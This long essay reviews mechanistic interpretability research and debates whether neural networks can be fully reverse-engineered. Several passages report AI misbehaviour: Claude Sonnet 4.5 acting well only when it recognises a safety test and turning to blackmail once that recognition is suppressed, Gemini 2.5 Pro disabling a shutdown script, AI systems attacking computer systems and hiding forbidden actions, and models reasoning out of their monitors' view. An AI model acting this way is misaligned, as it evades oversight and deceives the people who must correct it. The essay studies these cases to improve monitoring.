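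ARC defends estimates as a test of whether an explanation contains the information that matters. Even a readable account of the 432-weight network is incomplete if it cannot be used to predict how often the network errs. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) compares this with physics, where people who understand a system can usually predict roughly what an experiment will show. It is easy to measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

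Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation of this kind. He gives less than even odds that finding such explanations for trained networks is not much harder than training them. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

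## The view that a complete formal account is the wrong goal

Given odds like Christiano's, many researchers would work on something else. Two claims can justify that choice. The first is that a large network cannot be reduced to a readable algorithm, either because none exists or because people could never find or understand it. The second is that a reduction may be possible but would take too many resources, or arrive too late, to be useful. Someone who rejects the first claim can still accept the second.

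### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue for a view close to the first claim: large networks are complex systems whose behaviour is hard to compress into simple mechanisms. The *Reverse engineering* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists their essay among the critiques of that field and estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work in it full time.

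Air follows short, exact equations, but nobody has a short rule for predicting whether it will rain in Paris next week, so forecasters have to simulate the atmosphere in detail. They also use concepts such as storms and fronts, which are useful even though they have no precise boundaries. A neural network has exact equations too, and its answers may likewise depend on so many small influences that every short account omits some that matter.

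Human language gives a reason to expect this. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023) records a debate between Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability research, and Lucius Bushnaq, who later led the work on VPD. Segerie points out that linguists' descriptions of language are always incomplete, and that any definition of an everyday object has counterexamples, as does the definition of a human as a "featherless biped". A network that handles such concepts well may contain nothing simpler than the concepts themselves.

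A reader commenting on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) generalises the point, arguing that AI systems inherit so much of the world's detail that no person can hold it all in mind. Someone could look up only the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it. ARC's imagined "anti-early curve detector" raises the same problem for a single neuron.

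These arguments count more against an account that is short, or that fits in one person's head, than against a long account made of exact parts. No engineer knows every line of an operating system, yet each function does exactly what its code specifies. Bushnaq adds that some of a language model's bulk is probably stored facts, which take a long time to list but are easy to understand, like the contents of a hard disk. The difficult part is how the model selects which fact to retrieve. Complexity alone does not determine whether that part divides into exact functions, because operating systems and the weather are both complex, but only operating systems divide this way.

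### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team would no longer aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, it would work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities) and measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

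The main example for this view comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model no longer misbehaved in these tests, but it had become better at recognising them and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

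Nanda and colleagues say that progress in ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own, disappointed them. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and steadily reduced the reconstruction error, without knowing how small it needed to be or what a smaller error would let them do. In practical tests, they expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the related disappointment that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

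The team also lists technical obstacles. These include superposition, especially where a feature is spread over several layers, and the errors of replacement networks. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one. Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a backup that normally adds nothing adds 4 once the component is gone. The score falls by only 1, so the component looks unimportant. Current systems also produce long chains of text, with random choices of token and calls to other software along the way, so an exact account of how a model picks one token covers one step among thousands. Networks designed to be readable from the start avoid some of these problems, but the team saw no sign that this approach would become cheap enough to use for the most capable models.

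All of this is evidence that a complete formal account is difficult to produce. Self-repair, for example, undermines experiments that disable one part at a time, but VPD, published later, tests many combinations of parts. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that they "can't rule out" ambitious goals working with more time and investment. Nanda appears to have been more pessimistic in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, whose summary is that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

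The team's other reasons concern time and need. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. These reasons would hold even if someone proved that a complete reduction was possible but would take thirty years.

Some questions about a model's behaviour can also be answered without a formal reduction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Researchers investigated this without needing to examine the model's activations. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

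### Anthropic's change of aim

That method works only while models write down the reasoning that matters, and Anthropic's interpretability team says it changed its priorities partly because this is becoming less true. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those components interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models "at different levels of abstraction".

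Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who monitor such models therefore have more reason to inspect activations. Lindsey's other main reason for inspecting activations is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

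Both reasons concern whether a full decomposition is needed, not whether it is possible. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. This is evidence about the relative difficulty of the two methods from a team that has tried both. The announcement came some weeks after Cammarata's optimistic essay about neurons, but the shift it describes had been under way for a year, so it should not be read as a judgment on that essay.

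### Turning activations into text

The translation method shows what can replace formal components. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system made from three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays fixed and supplies the activations. Researchers modify the second, the verbaliser, to write an English passage about an activation, and the third, the reconstructor, to produce an activation from that passage alone.

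If a is the original activation, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, the round trip is

a → V(a) → R(V(a)),

and the system's score is the similarity between R(V(a)) and a. Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so nobody can supply correct descriptions to train on. The score avoids this problem by rewarding any text from which the reconstructor can recover the numbers. Training starts with uninformative text and poor reconstructions, and both improve together.

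When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's text included "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model wrote it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the verbaliser's texts contained signs 16 per cent of the time that the model recognised the test, though the model never wrote this down. The figure was 26 per cent for problems from a popular coding benchmark and below 1 per cent for real conversations. The low figure for real conversations shows that the verbaliser does not describe everything as a test. But real conversations differ from coding tests in many other ways, so the comparison does not establish that 16 or 26 per cent is accurate.

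Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor with access to the texts, but not to the training data, identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the texts, the rate was below 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The texts improved the rate greatly, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

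The verbaliser's texts can be false. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a document that did not contain them. Readers can catch that error by checking the document, but they have no comparable record of the model's internal reasoning. Reconstructing the activation from the text does not solve this problem. If the verbaliser wrote "the user is angry" whenever the activation encoded "this is a test", the reconstructor, which trains on the same texts, could learn to turn those words back into the right activation and score perfectly. Both networks begin as copies of a language model, which probably makes the ordinary meanings of words the easiest for them to learn to use, but a high score does not require those meanings. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes rather than trusting single statements, and try to confirm findings by other methods.

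Even a true text would not be a formal specification. For example, the passage "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" gives no rule for which activations would make it true or for what the next layer does with them. It describes the network's state on one input, whereas a component function describes how a part responds to every input. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. The verbaliser and reconstructor are themselves large networks whose workings remain unexplained.

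The method takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Even so, according to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors on deployed models that are based on tools for translating activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Laws of learning in place of algorithms

Giving up on an algorithm does not have to mean giving up on mathematics. Simon and colleagues propose a theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. They note that nothing about training is hidden. The standard rule changes the weights θ at each step according to

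θ_new = θ − η·∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers can record every quantity in it. The difficulty is that billions of weights interact, and Simon and colleagues suggest treating this as physicists treat a gas, by predicting a few aggregate quantities and not following each particle.

They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits, such as infinite width, that make the mathematics easier, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings such as step size, and patterns that recur across different networks. The best-known empirical laws are scaling laws, which predict how the loss falls as models and datasets grow.

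A network with just two weights illustrates the first kind. It multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and training should make it multiply by a target number s in total. Let u be the product w1·w2. If the weights start equal and training takes very small steps on the squared error, u changes over time at the rate 2u(s − u), which gives

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is the starting value. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the network has reached only 5 per cent of its target at time 2 but 96 per cent at time 5. Progress is slow at first because the rate is proportional to u, which is still tiny. With s = 4, the network gets halfway at time 1.04 instead of 3.45, so it learns a strong relationship sooner than a weak one.

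The formula is exact and testable, but it describes how a network learns, not the steps a trained network carries out. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They want a theory that sacrifices detail for insight, since a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. They expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, the kinds whose exact algorithms are best established. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Learning mechanics could therefore succeed completely without settling whether a particular language model contains a readable program.

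### The case for keeping the ambitious aim

Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replies that partial tools can stop working without anyone noticing. Gao compares using them to fixing a program by changing settings until the fault disappears. The fix may hold for years or fail the next day, and the person who made it cannot tell which. Someone who understands the mechanism has a better idea of which changes would break the fix. Gao expects AGI to differ greatly from current models, so this warning would matter most when researchers move to AGI.

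The Sonnet 4.5 case supports both the concern and the pragmatic approach. According to Google DeepMind's account, several of the directions Anthropic tried completely stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, yet did not make it resort to blackmail in a test scenario, while another direction did lead to blackmail. An auditor who had stopped after trying one of the directions that didn't lead to blackmail might have concluded that the model was safe. Anthropic's researchers found the difference by trying more directions, but without an account of the mechanism they had no clear point at which to stop.

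The two sides also disagree about how to measure progress. Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, like any other approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this makes interpretability methods compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't examine the model's internals, so research survives by winning that comparison rather than by producing understanding. Gao proposes measuring understanding itself. Researchers could, for example, replace a network's activations with values predicted from the written explanations and check whether performance suffers. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind that Gao knows of, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time.

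There has been progress by those weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model decides whether a sentence should continue with "John" or "Mary". Their circuit left out the MLP layers and contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new networks with very few connections to do this, so the improvement does not yet apply to models already in use.

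In his defence in the 2023 debate, Bushnaq applies to large language models the argument that a network which generalises must contain some compact regularity. In the two-weight network, any pair of weights whose product is s fits perfectly, such as 1 and s, or 2 and s/2. These solutions form a curve, and the network behaves as if it had one adjustable number instead of two. Bushnaq argues that the same thing happens on a vast scale in real networks, which end up far simpler than their number of weights suggests. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has weights, would use all of them to fit its training data and would fail on new text, which GPT-3 can handle.

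Segerie called this probably one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but replied that the argument doesn't show that people could understand the short description. One commenter adds that a description with 100 million numbers would be much shorter than a list of a trillion weights but still far too long to read. Bushnaq called it a leap of faith to go further, from a short description to one that resembles a step-by-step algorithm.

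Defenders also think critics read too much into a few years of slow progress. Bushnaq said in 2023 that interpretability had almost no practical use, and compared it to early quantum mechanics. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could not have planned the uses of their theories in advance, especially under a ten-year limit. These comparisons show that a slow programme can still succeed, but they could just as easily be used to defend one that is failing. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers more specific support, crediting the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) with inspiring better designs for another type of language model.

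Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible" but defends the attempt as a large bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded. Nanda and colleagues consider the attempt one bet among several and want it to continue. In practice, they disagree about which approach the next researcher to enter the field should work on. A person's answer depends on how soon they expect AGI as well as on what they believe about neural networks.

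## Is what an explanation leaves out noise or computation?

Nearly every explanation of a trained network leaves a residual, meaning activations or behaviour that the explanation does not reproduce. The rotation formula for addition modulo 113 misses 5 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the hand-written curve detectors handle colours and textures less well than the learned ones. The short algorithm is the real mechanism if such residuals are noise left over from training. But if they contain computation, the algorithm is only part of the mechanism, and anyone who relies on it will mispredict the network wherever the missing part matters.

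A trained network's activations follow exactly from its input and weights, so "noise" cannot mean randomness here. A workable definition is that a residual is noise for a given behaviour if replacing it with the residual from an unrelated input leaves that behaviour unchanged. In the modular-addition network, removing the residual from the scores lowered the loss. If the replacement does change the behaviour, the residual is part of the computation, even if it follows no short rule.

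### Swapping activations to test an explanation

Researchers usually test whether a part matters by ablation, which means overwriting its activation and measuring how the behaviour changes. The result depends on what they overwrite it with. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on every input and a later bias of −10 cancels it. The neuron carries no information, but setting it to zero leaves the bias uncancelled and may break the network. Setting it to its average avoids that problem, but for neurons that do vary, it also removes variation that normally affects later parts. Resampling instead copies in the part's activation from a different, randomly chosen input, so the value stays realistic but carries no information about the current input.

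Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses resampling to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step. The method then replaces activations wherever the explanation implies that this is harmless. Parts that the explanation ignores receive activations from random inputs, while parts that it covers receive activations from other inputs on which their step has the same result.

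Redwood's researchers tried this on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to their explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind. A third head reads from right to left, counting up for each closing parenthesis and down for each opening one, and checks that the count never falls below zero. A string that passes all these checks is balanced.

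For the balanced string `()()`, the method might give the first two heads their activations from `())(`, which has two parentheses of each kind but closes one too early. It might give the third head its activations from `()))`, which passes the depth test but has too many closing parentheses. Neither string is balanced, but the explanation predicts that the network will still answer "balanced", because each head's activations come from a string that passes that head's test.

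Redwood's score is 0 per cent if the loss is as high as when researchers shuffle the correct answers among the strings (4.30), and 100 per cent if it is as low as the intact network's (0.0003). Under the full explanation the loss was 1.22, which gives a score of 1 − 1.22/4.30, or 72 per cent. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent, roughly the share of strings that were balanced, would score higher, with a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network still classified 82 per cent of strings correctly, against 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high because it was very confident even when it was wrong. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that he did not really know what such percentages mean.

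The missing 28 per cent was partly computation. The researchers had assumed that a first-layer head attends only to the current and later positions, but it also attends a little to earlier ones. Including this in the depth test raised the score for that branch of the explanation from 77 to 84 per cent. In the other branch, they approximated the same head's output with a formula based on the proportion of opening parentheses, then swapped the residual freely between strings. The score stayed at 88 per cent, so that residual was noise by the definition above.

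An explanation can also score highly despite leaving out mechanisms, because the effects of two omitted mechanisms can cancel out, as the effects of two pieces can in VPD. Redwood Research warns that this can happen when an explanation ignores parts that hold a behaviour back.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Replacement networks have a more explicit residual. A sparse autoencoder writes a list of activations x as

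x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x).

Each v is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input (usually zero), and b is a constant. The error ε(x) is whatever remains of x. When researchers say that an autoencoder leaves 4 per cent "unexplained", they usually mean the average squared length of ε(x) divided by the average squared distance of x from its mean.

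This percentage measures the size of the error but is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a language model's activation pattern for a concept into two components. One component, tied to the words the model was disposed to produce, held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for the same component of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the other component, which held over 90 per cent of the variance, did so in 5 per cent. A small autoencoder error could likewise leave out something essential to the model's output, while a large one could do no harm.

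If the error were unrelated to the input, no formula could predict it from the activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested the simplest kind of formula, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. They fitted it on 150,000 activations from models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families and checked it on another 97,000. They scored it with R², which is 0 for a formula that does no better than always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction.

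They predicted both the error vector, which is what the autoencoder leaves out of each activation, and the vector's squared length. R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the vector, depending on the autoencoder, and from 0.70 to 0.95 for its squared length. Predicting the size of an error identifies the inputs that an autoencoder handles badly, but not the information it loses on them. Large and small autoencoders mostly handled the same tokens badly.

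The vector result allowed Engels and colleagues to divide the error into a part that the weighted sum predicts and a remainder. In the middle layers, as autoencoders with the same sparsity grew, the predictable part shrank while the remainder stayed roughly constant. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance follows the fitted curve

0.186 + 2.708·d^(−0.317),

where d is the number of features. The curve gives 31 per cent for 16,000 features and 22 per cent for a million, and never falls below 18.6 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that this floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone measured. It describes one family of autoencoders and does not prove that every method must leave an error of that size.

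Engels and colleagues suggest three sources for the error. The autoencoder may not have learned some features yet, the activations may contain a dense component that no small set of features can capture, and the autoencoder may introduce mistakes of its own. Mistakes of this last kind arise outside the network, so they are neither noise nor computation in it. Engels and colleagues suspect that they make up most of the remainder. In support, they found that a second autoencoder trained on the remainder left more unexplained than one trained on the predictable part (59 per cent against 54) and had features that were harder to interpret.

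When the researchers ran the model on an autoencoder's reconstruction, adding back either part of the error reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't show that both parts carry computation, because adding back a mistake the autoencoder introduced would also reduce the loss, by cancelling that mistake.

Some evidence favours noise. In earlier work on scaling, Gao and others trained autoencoders on random Gaussian data and found that error fell far more slowly with autoencoder size than it did on GPT-2's activations. A noisy component in real activations would therefore look much like a floor on the error. But data can look random to an autoencoder and still be useful to the network, just as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key.

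Shi and colleagues conclude that the errors contain structure, but that nobody has shown that this structure consists of interpretable features, or that the unpredictable remainder consists of more complicated features. They also correct the common summary that about half of the error is predictable. The R² figures are averages over individual activations, which vary by different amounts, so they need not equal the predictable share of the total error.

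### Removing errors and carrying them along

A more direct test is to delete the error terms and see what the model can no longer do. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how the small language model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They built circuits from autoencoder features and error terms. Fewer than 100 of these accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

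The errors made up only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, but Marks and colleagues found that removing them from the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Removing them from the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers did less harm. The researchers replaced each error with its average, so the damage came from losing the part that varied between inputs.

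The features alone therefore cannot reproduce the model's behaviour, but the damage might come from information that the autoencoders missed or from mistakes that they introduced. Engels and colleagues recount that one researcher found autoencoder errors hurt a language model's performance more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors were unusual. Follow-up work replaced the random changes with steps in the direction from one real activation to another, and the difference disappeared. The errors disturb a model about as much as ordinary differences between inputs do. They are structured in that sense, but this is not evidence that they hide a separate mechanism.

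Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, replaces a model's MLP layers with a transcoder whose features can contribute to several later layers. It then graphs how features influence one another and the output on a chosen prompt. The graph also includes error nodes, which add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the original layer's output on that prompt.

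As a result, the replacement matches the original on that prompt by construction. If a layer outputs 4.0 and the transcoder gives 3.2, the error node adds 0.8 and the total is exactly 4.0. A transcoder that always gave 0 would also match, with an error node of 4.0, so the match does not measure how good the explanation is. The error node also doesn't provide a rule for new prompts, because calculating its value requires running the original layer again.

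The share of influence that passes through error nodes is more informative. In an 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, followed paths that avoided error nodes, compared with 37 per cent for an older design with a separate transcoder for each layer. Part of the difference may be due to shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to pass through an error node. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues stress that shares of variance, paths and prompts measure different things, so they can't be converted into one another or combined into a single figure for how much remains unexplained.

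### Whether circuits make the same mistakes

We can also examine a residual by looking at the model's errors. A circuit that is the real mechanism should give the same wrong answers as the model, while one that only performs the same task will often be right where the model is wrong.

The best-studied example is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which chooses between "John" and "Mary" in the example mentioned earlier. A typical prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and the correct next word is "Sara". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Nine heads in the first seven layers help detect that "Courtney" has appeared twice. Four "S-inhibition" heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output, and eight backup heads take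 over if the name movers are disabled. Two more heads lower the copied name's score. In short, the algorithm is to find the two names, rule out the repeated one, and output the other.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts and found that it preferred the wrong name on 884. They then tested four circuits, the hand-built one and three found by software, on all 884 mistakes and on 10,000 prompts the model got right. In each test, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with average ones. The table also gives a standard faithfulness score, the share of the model's average preference for the correct name that each circuit preserves.

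| Circuit | Standard faithfulness score | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so tossing a coin would reproduce half of the model's mistakes. The circuits do worse than a coin because they mostly give the correct answer where the model does not. Some circuits score above 1 for the same reason, as they favour the correct name more strongly than the model does. This happened even though the software searched for circuits that match the model's full output, with no extra reward for correct answers.

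The hand-built circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes, and not only because they are close calls that a small inaccuracy could tip the other way. When Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin, the circuit matched 94.9 per cent of the correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the mistakes. The rarity of mistakes does not fully explain the gap either. When the researchers gave mistakes half of the total weight in one circuit search, the share of reproduced mistakes rose from 9.3 to 37 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91 per cent.

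The failure was milder in other settings. Replacing omitted parts with activations from other prompts, instead of averages, raised the hand-built circuit's agreement on mistakes to 40.6 per cent and lowered its agreement on correct answers to 91.2 per cent. In a task about documenting Python functions, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the mistakes and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers. On science questions, close calls accounted for much of the gap in some models. The failure is common but not universal, and its size depends on what replaces the omitted parts.

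### Finding the missing computation

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the hand-built circuit had left out. They considered 3,574 ways of restoring a head's output at a particular position in the sentence, and selected 63. On 26,000 fresh prompts, on which the model made 225 mistakes, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the mistakes, up from 14.2 per cent for the original circuit. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random extensions of similar structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the mistakes, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20 per cent.

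They traced how the 137 newly reproduced mistakes arose. In the example above, the model wrongly answers "Courtney", and the object "bone" contributes to the mistake. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which fail to steer the name movers away from "Courtney". When the researchers replaced the object information with that from a prompt about a "snack", the extended circuit gave the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. A smaller group of mistakes came from five first-layer heads that changed how later heads retrieved the correct name.

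This residual was computation by the definition above, since specific heads carried specific information that changed the answer. It was still noise relative to the task, because whether someone gives a bone or a snack does not affect who receives it. Superposition would produce effects like this if the directions for objects overlapped slightly with those for names, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also do not know which property of the word "bone" matters, so the exact account of these mistakes lists heads and positions but gives no rule such as "rule out the repeated name".

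The extension also lengthened the explanation. The original circuit had 26 heads, each at one position, while the new one has 89 such parts and still does not account for a quarter of the mistakes.

### Whether better methods will remove the residual

Defenders of exact recovery can point out that what explanations leave out has often shrunk as methods or explanations improved. Redwood's first account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, recovered 35 per cent of a small language model's performance. A revised account, which allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and made two other changes, recovered 86 per cent. The modular-addition explanation also reportedly did well under causal scrubbing.

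A residual can also come from describing something simple in the wrong terms. Sparse autoencoders use straight directions, so they need many features to approximate a circle, and more for a closer fit. The network that adds by rotation represents numbers as points on circles. An autoencoder could leave an error there, even though a sine and a cosine describe each circle exactly. Shi and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a language model represents character counts as points on a curve. A method that could detect curves might explain some of what autoencoders miss.

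However, explanations still do not fully pass the strictest tests. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits from models with very few connections. These circuits improved on earlier ones of similar detail but did not fully pass causal scrubbing. Shlegeris has said he knows of no very faithful explanation for any network beyond toy size and does not expect interpretability research to produce one. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after it published causal scrubbing, partly because of the method's results. Shlegeris suspects the method was not widely adopted because it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they deserve.

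Shrinking residuals are also weak evidence for a short algorithm if the explanation grows at the same time. On the fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B, going from 16,000 to a million features makes the explanation 64 times longer and reduces the unexplained variance by less than a third. Adding 63 parts to the indirect-object circuit brought more improvement relative to the added length, because it recovered most of the mistakes. Redwood's correction to the parenthesis explanation was better still, since it changed only one assumption. The useful comparison is therefore how much of the residual each addition removes, which ARC's surprise accounting is meant to measure in bits.

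Strong evidence that residuals are noise would come from an explanation of some ordinary language-model behaviour, much shorter than the part of the model it describes. Researchers would fix the explanation in advance, then swap its residuals freely between new inputs, including inputs chosen by an opponent. The model's answers would have to stay the same, including its mistakes. Even then, a residual that is harmless in every test could be large enough to prevent a proof.

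The opposite result would be harder to establish, because researchers would have to show both that swapping the residual changes the answers and that no method can reduce the residual without making the explanation nearly as long as the weights. A critic could always reply that a better method might succeed. Compiled networks would help, because their exact programs are known. If a method leaves a large residual on a compiled network, the method is at fault. If it recovers compiled programs completely but leaves a large residual that affects the answers on trained networks of similar size, the residual probably reflects what training produced.

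## Does a network have one correct description?

Two explanations might both reproduce everything a network does, including its mistakes, yet describe different internal steps. Anyone who calls one of them "the algorithm" then needs a further reason to prefer it.

Philosophers discussed an extreme version of this problem long before anyone studied the internals of language models. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every simple program. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through the physical states r1, r2, r3 and r4, one per second, and never repeats a state. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, and so runs a program that alternates between A and B. The same method works for any other sequence. If every such mapping counts, we learn nothing about an object from being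 told that it runs a program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only the states that happened to occur. A program also specifies what would have happened from other states and with other inputs, and nothing ensures that the rock would follow those rules. Chalmers found that requiring the object to follow them was still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial could do so for very simple programs. He therefore also required the program's state to have separate parts, each matched to a separate part of the object, with the same causal relations between them. Unlike a computer chip, a rock almost certainly fails that condition.

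### Testing a description by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a similar requirement that researchers can test on a neural network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The candidate algorithm consists of high-level variables, each calculated from earlier ones. An alignment map matches each variable to a separate part of the network's activations.

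The test is called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the activations that the map assigns to a variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The share of swaps on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that, for large models, researchers accept an algorithm that scores below 100 per cent as an approximate abstraction of the network.

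Take a network with three inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h2 = ReLU(c)

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

The network computes (a AND b) OR c. The obvious algorithm computes P = a AND b, then outputs P OR c. The map matches P to h1. On the base input (0, 1, 0), both the network and the algorithm output 0. The source input (1, 1, 0) gives P = 1, and swapping that value into the base run changes the algorithm's output to 1. Making the same swap in the network sets h1 to 1, and its output y also becomes 1. The network and the algorithm agree for all 64 pairs of base and source inputs, because h1 always equals P.

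A rival algorithm computes Q = a OR c and R = b OR c, then outputs Q AND R. It gives the right answer for all eight inputs, so comparing outputs cannot rule it out. On the base input (0, 1, 0), Q is 0 and R is 1, and on the source input (1, 0, 0), Q is 1. Replacing the base's Q with the source's changes the rival's output from 0 to 1. But both hidden neurons are 0 on both inputs, so swapping any part of the hidden layer leaves the network's output at 0. This single swap rules out the rival, whichever part of the hidden layer is supposed to hold Q.

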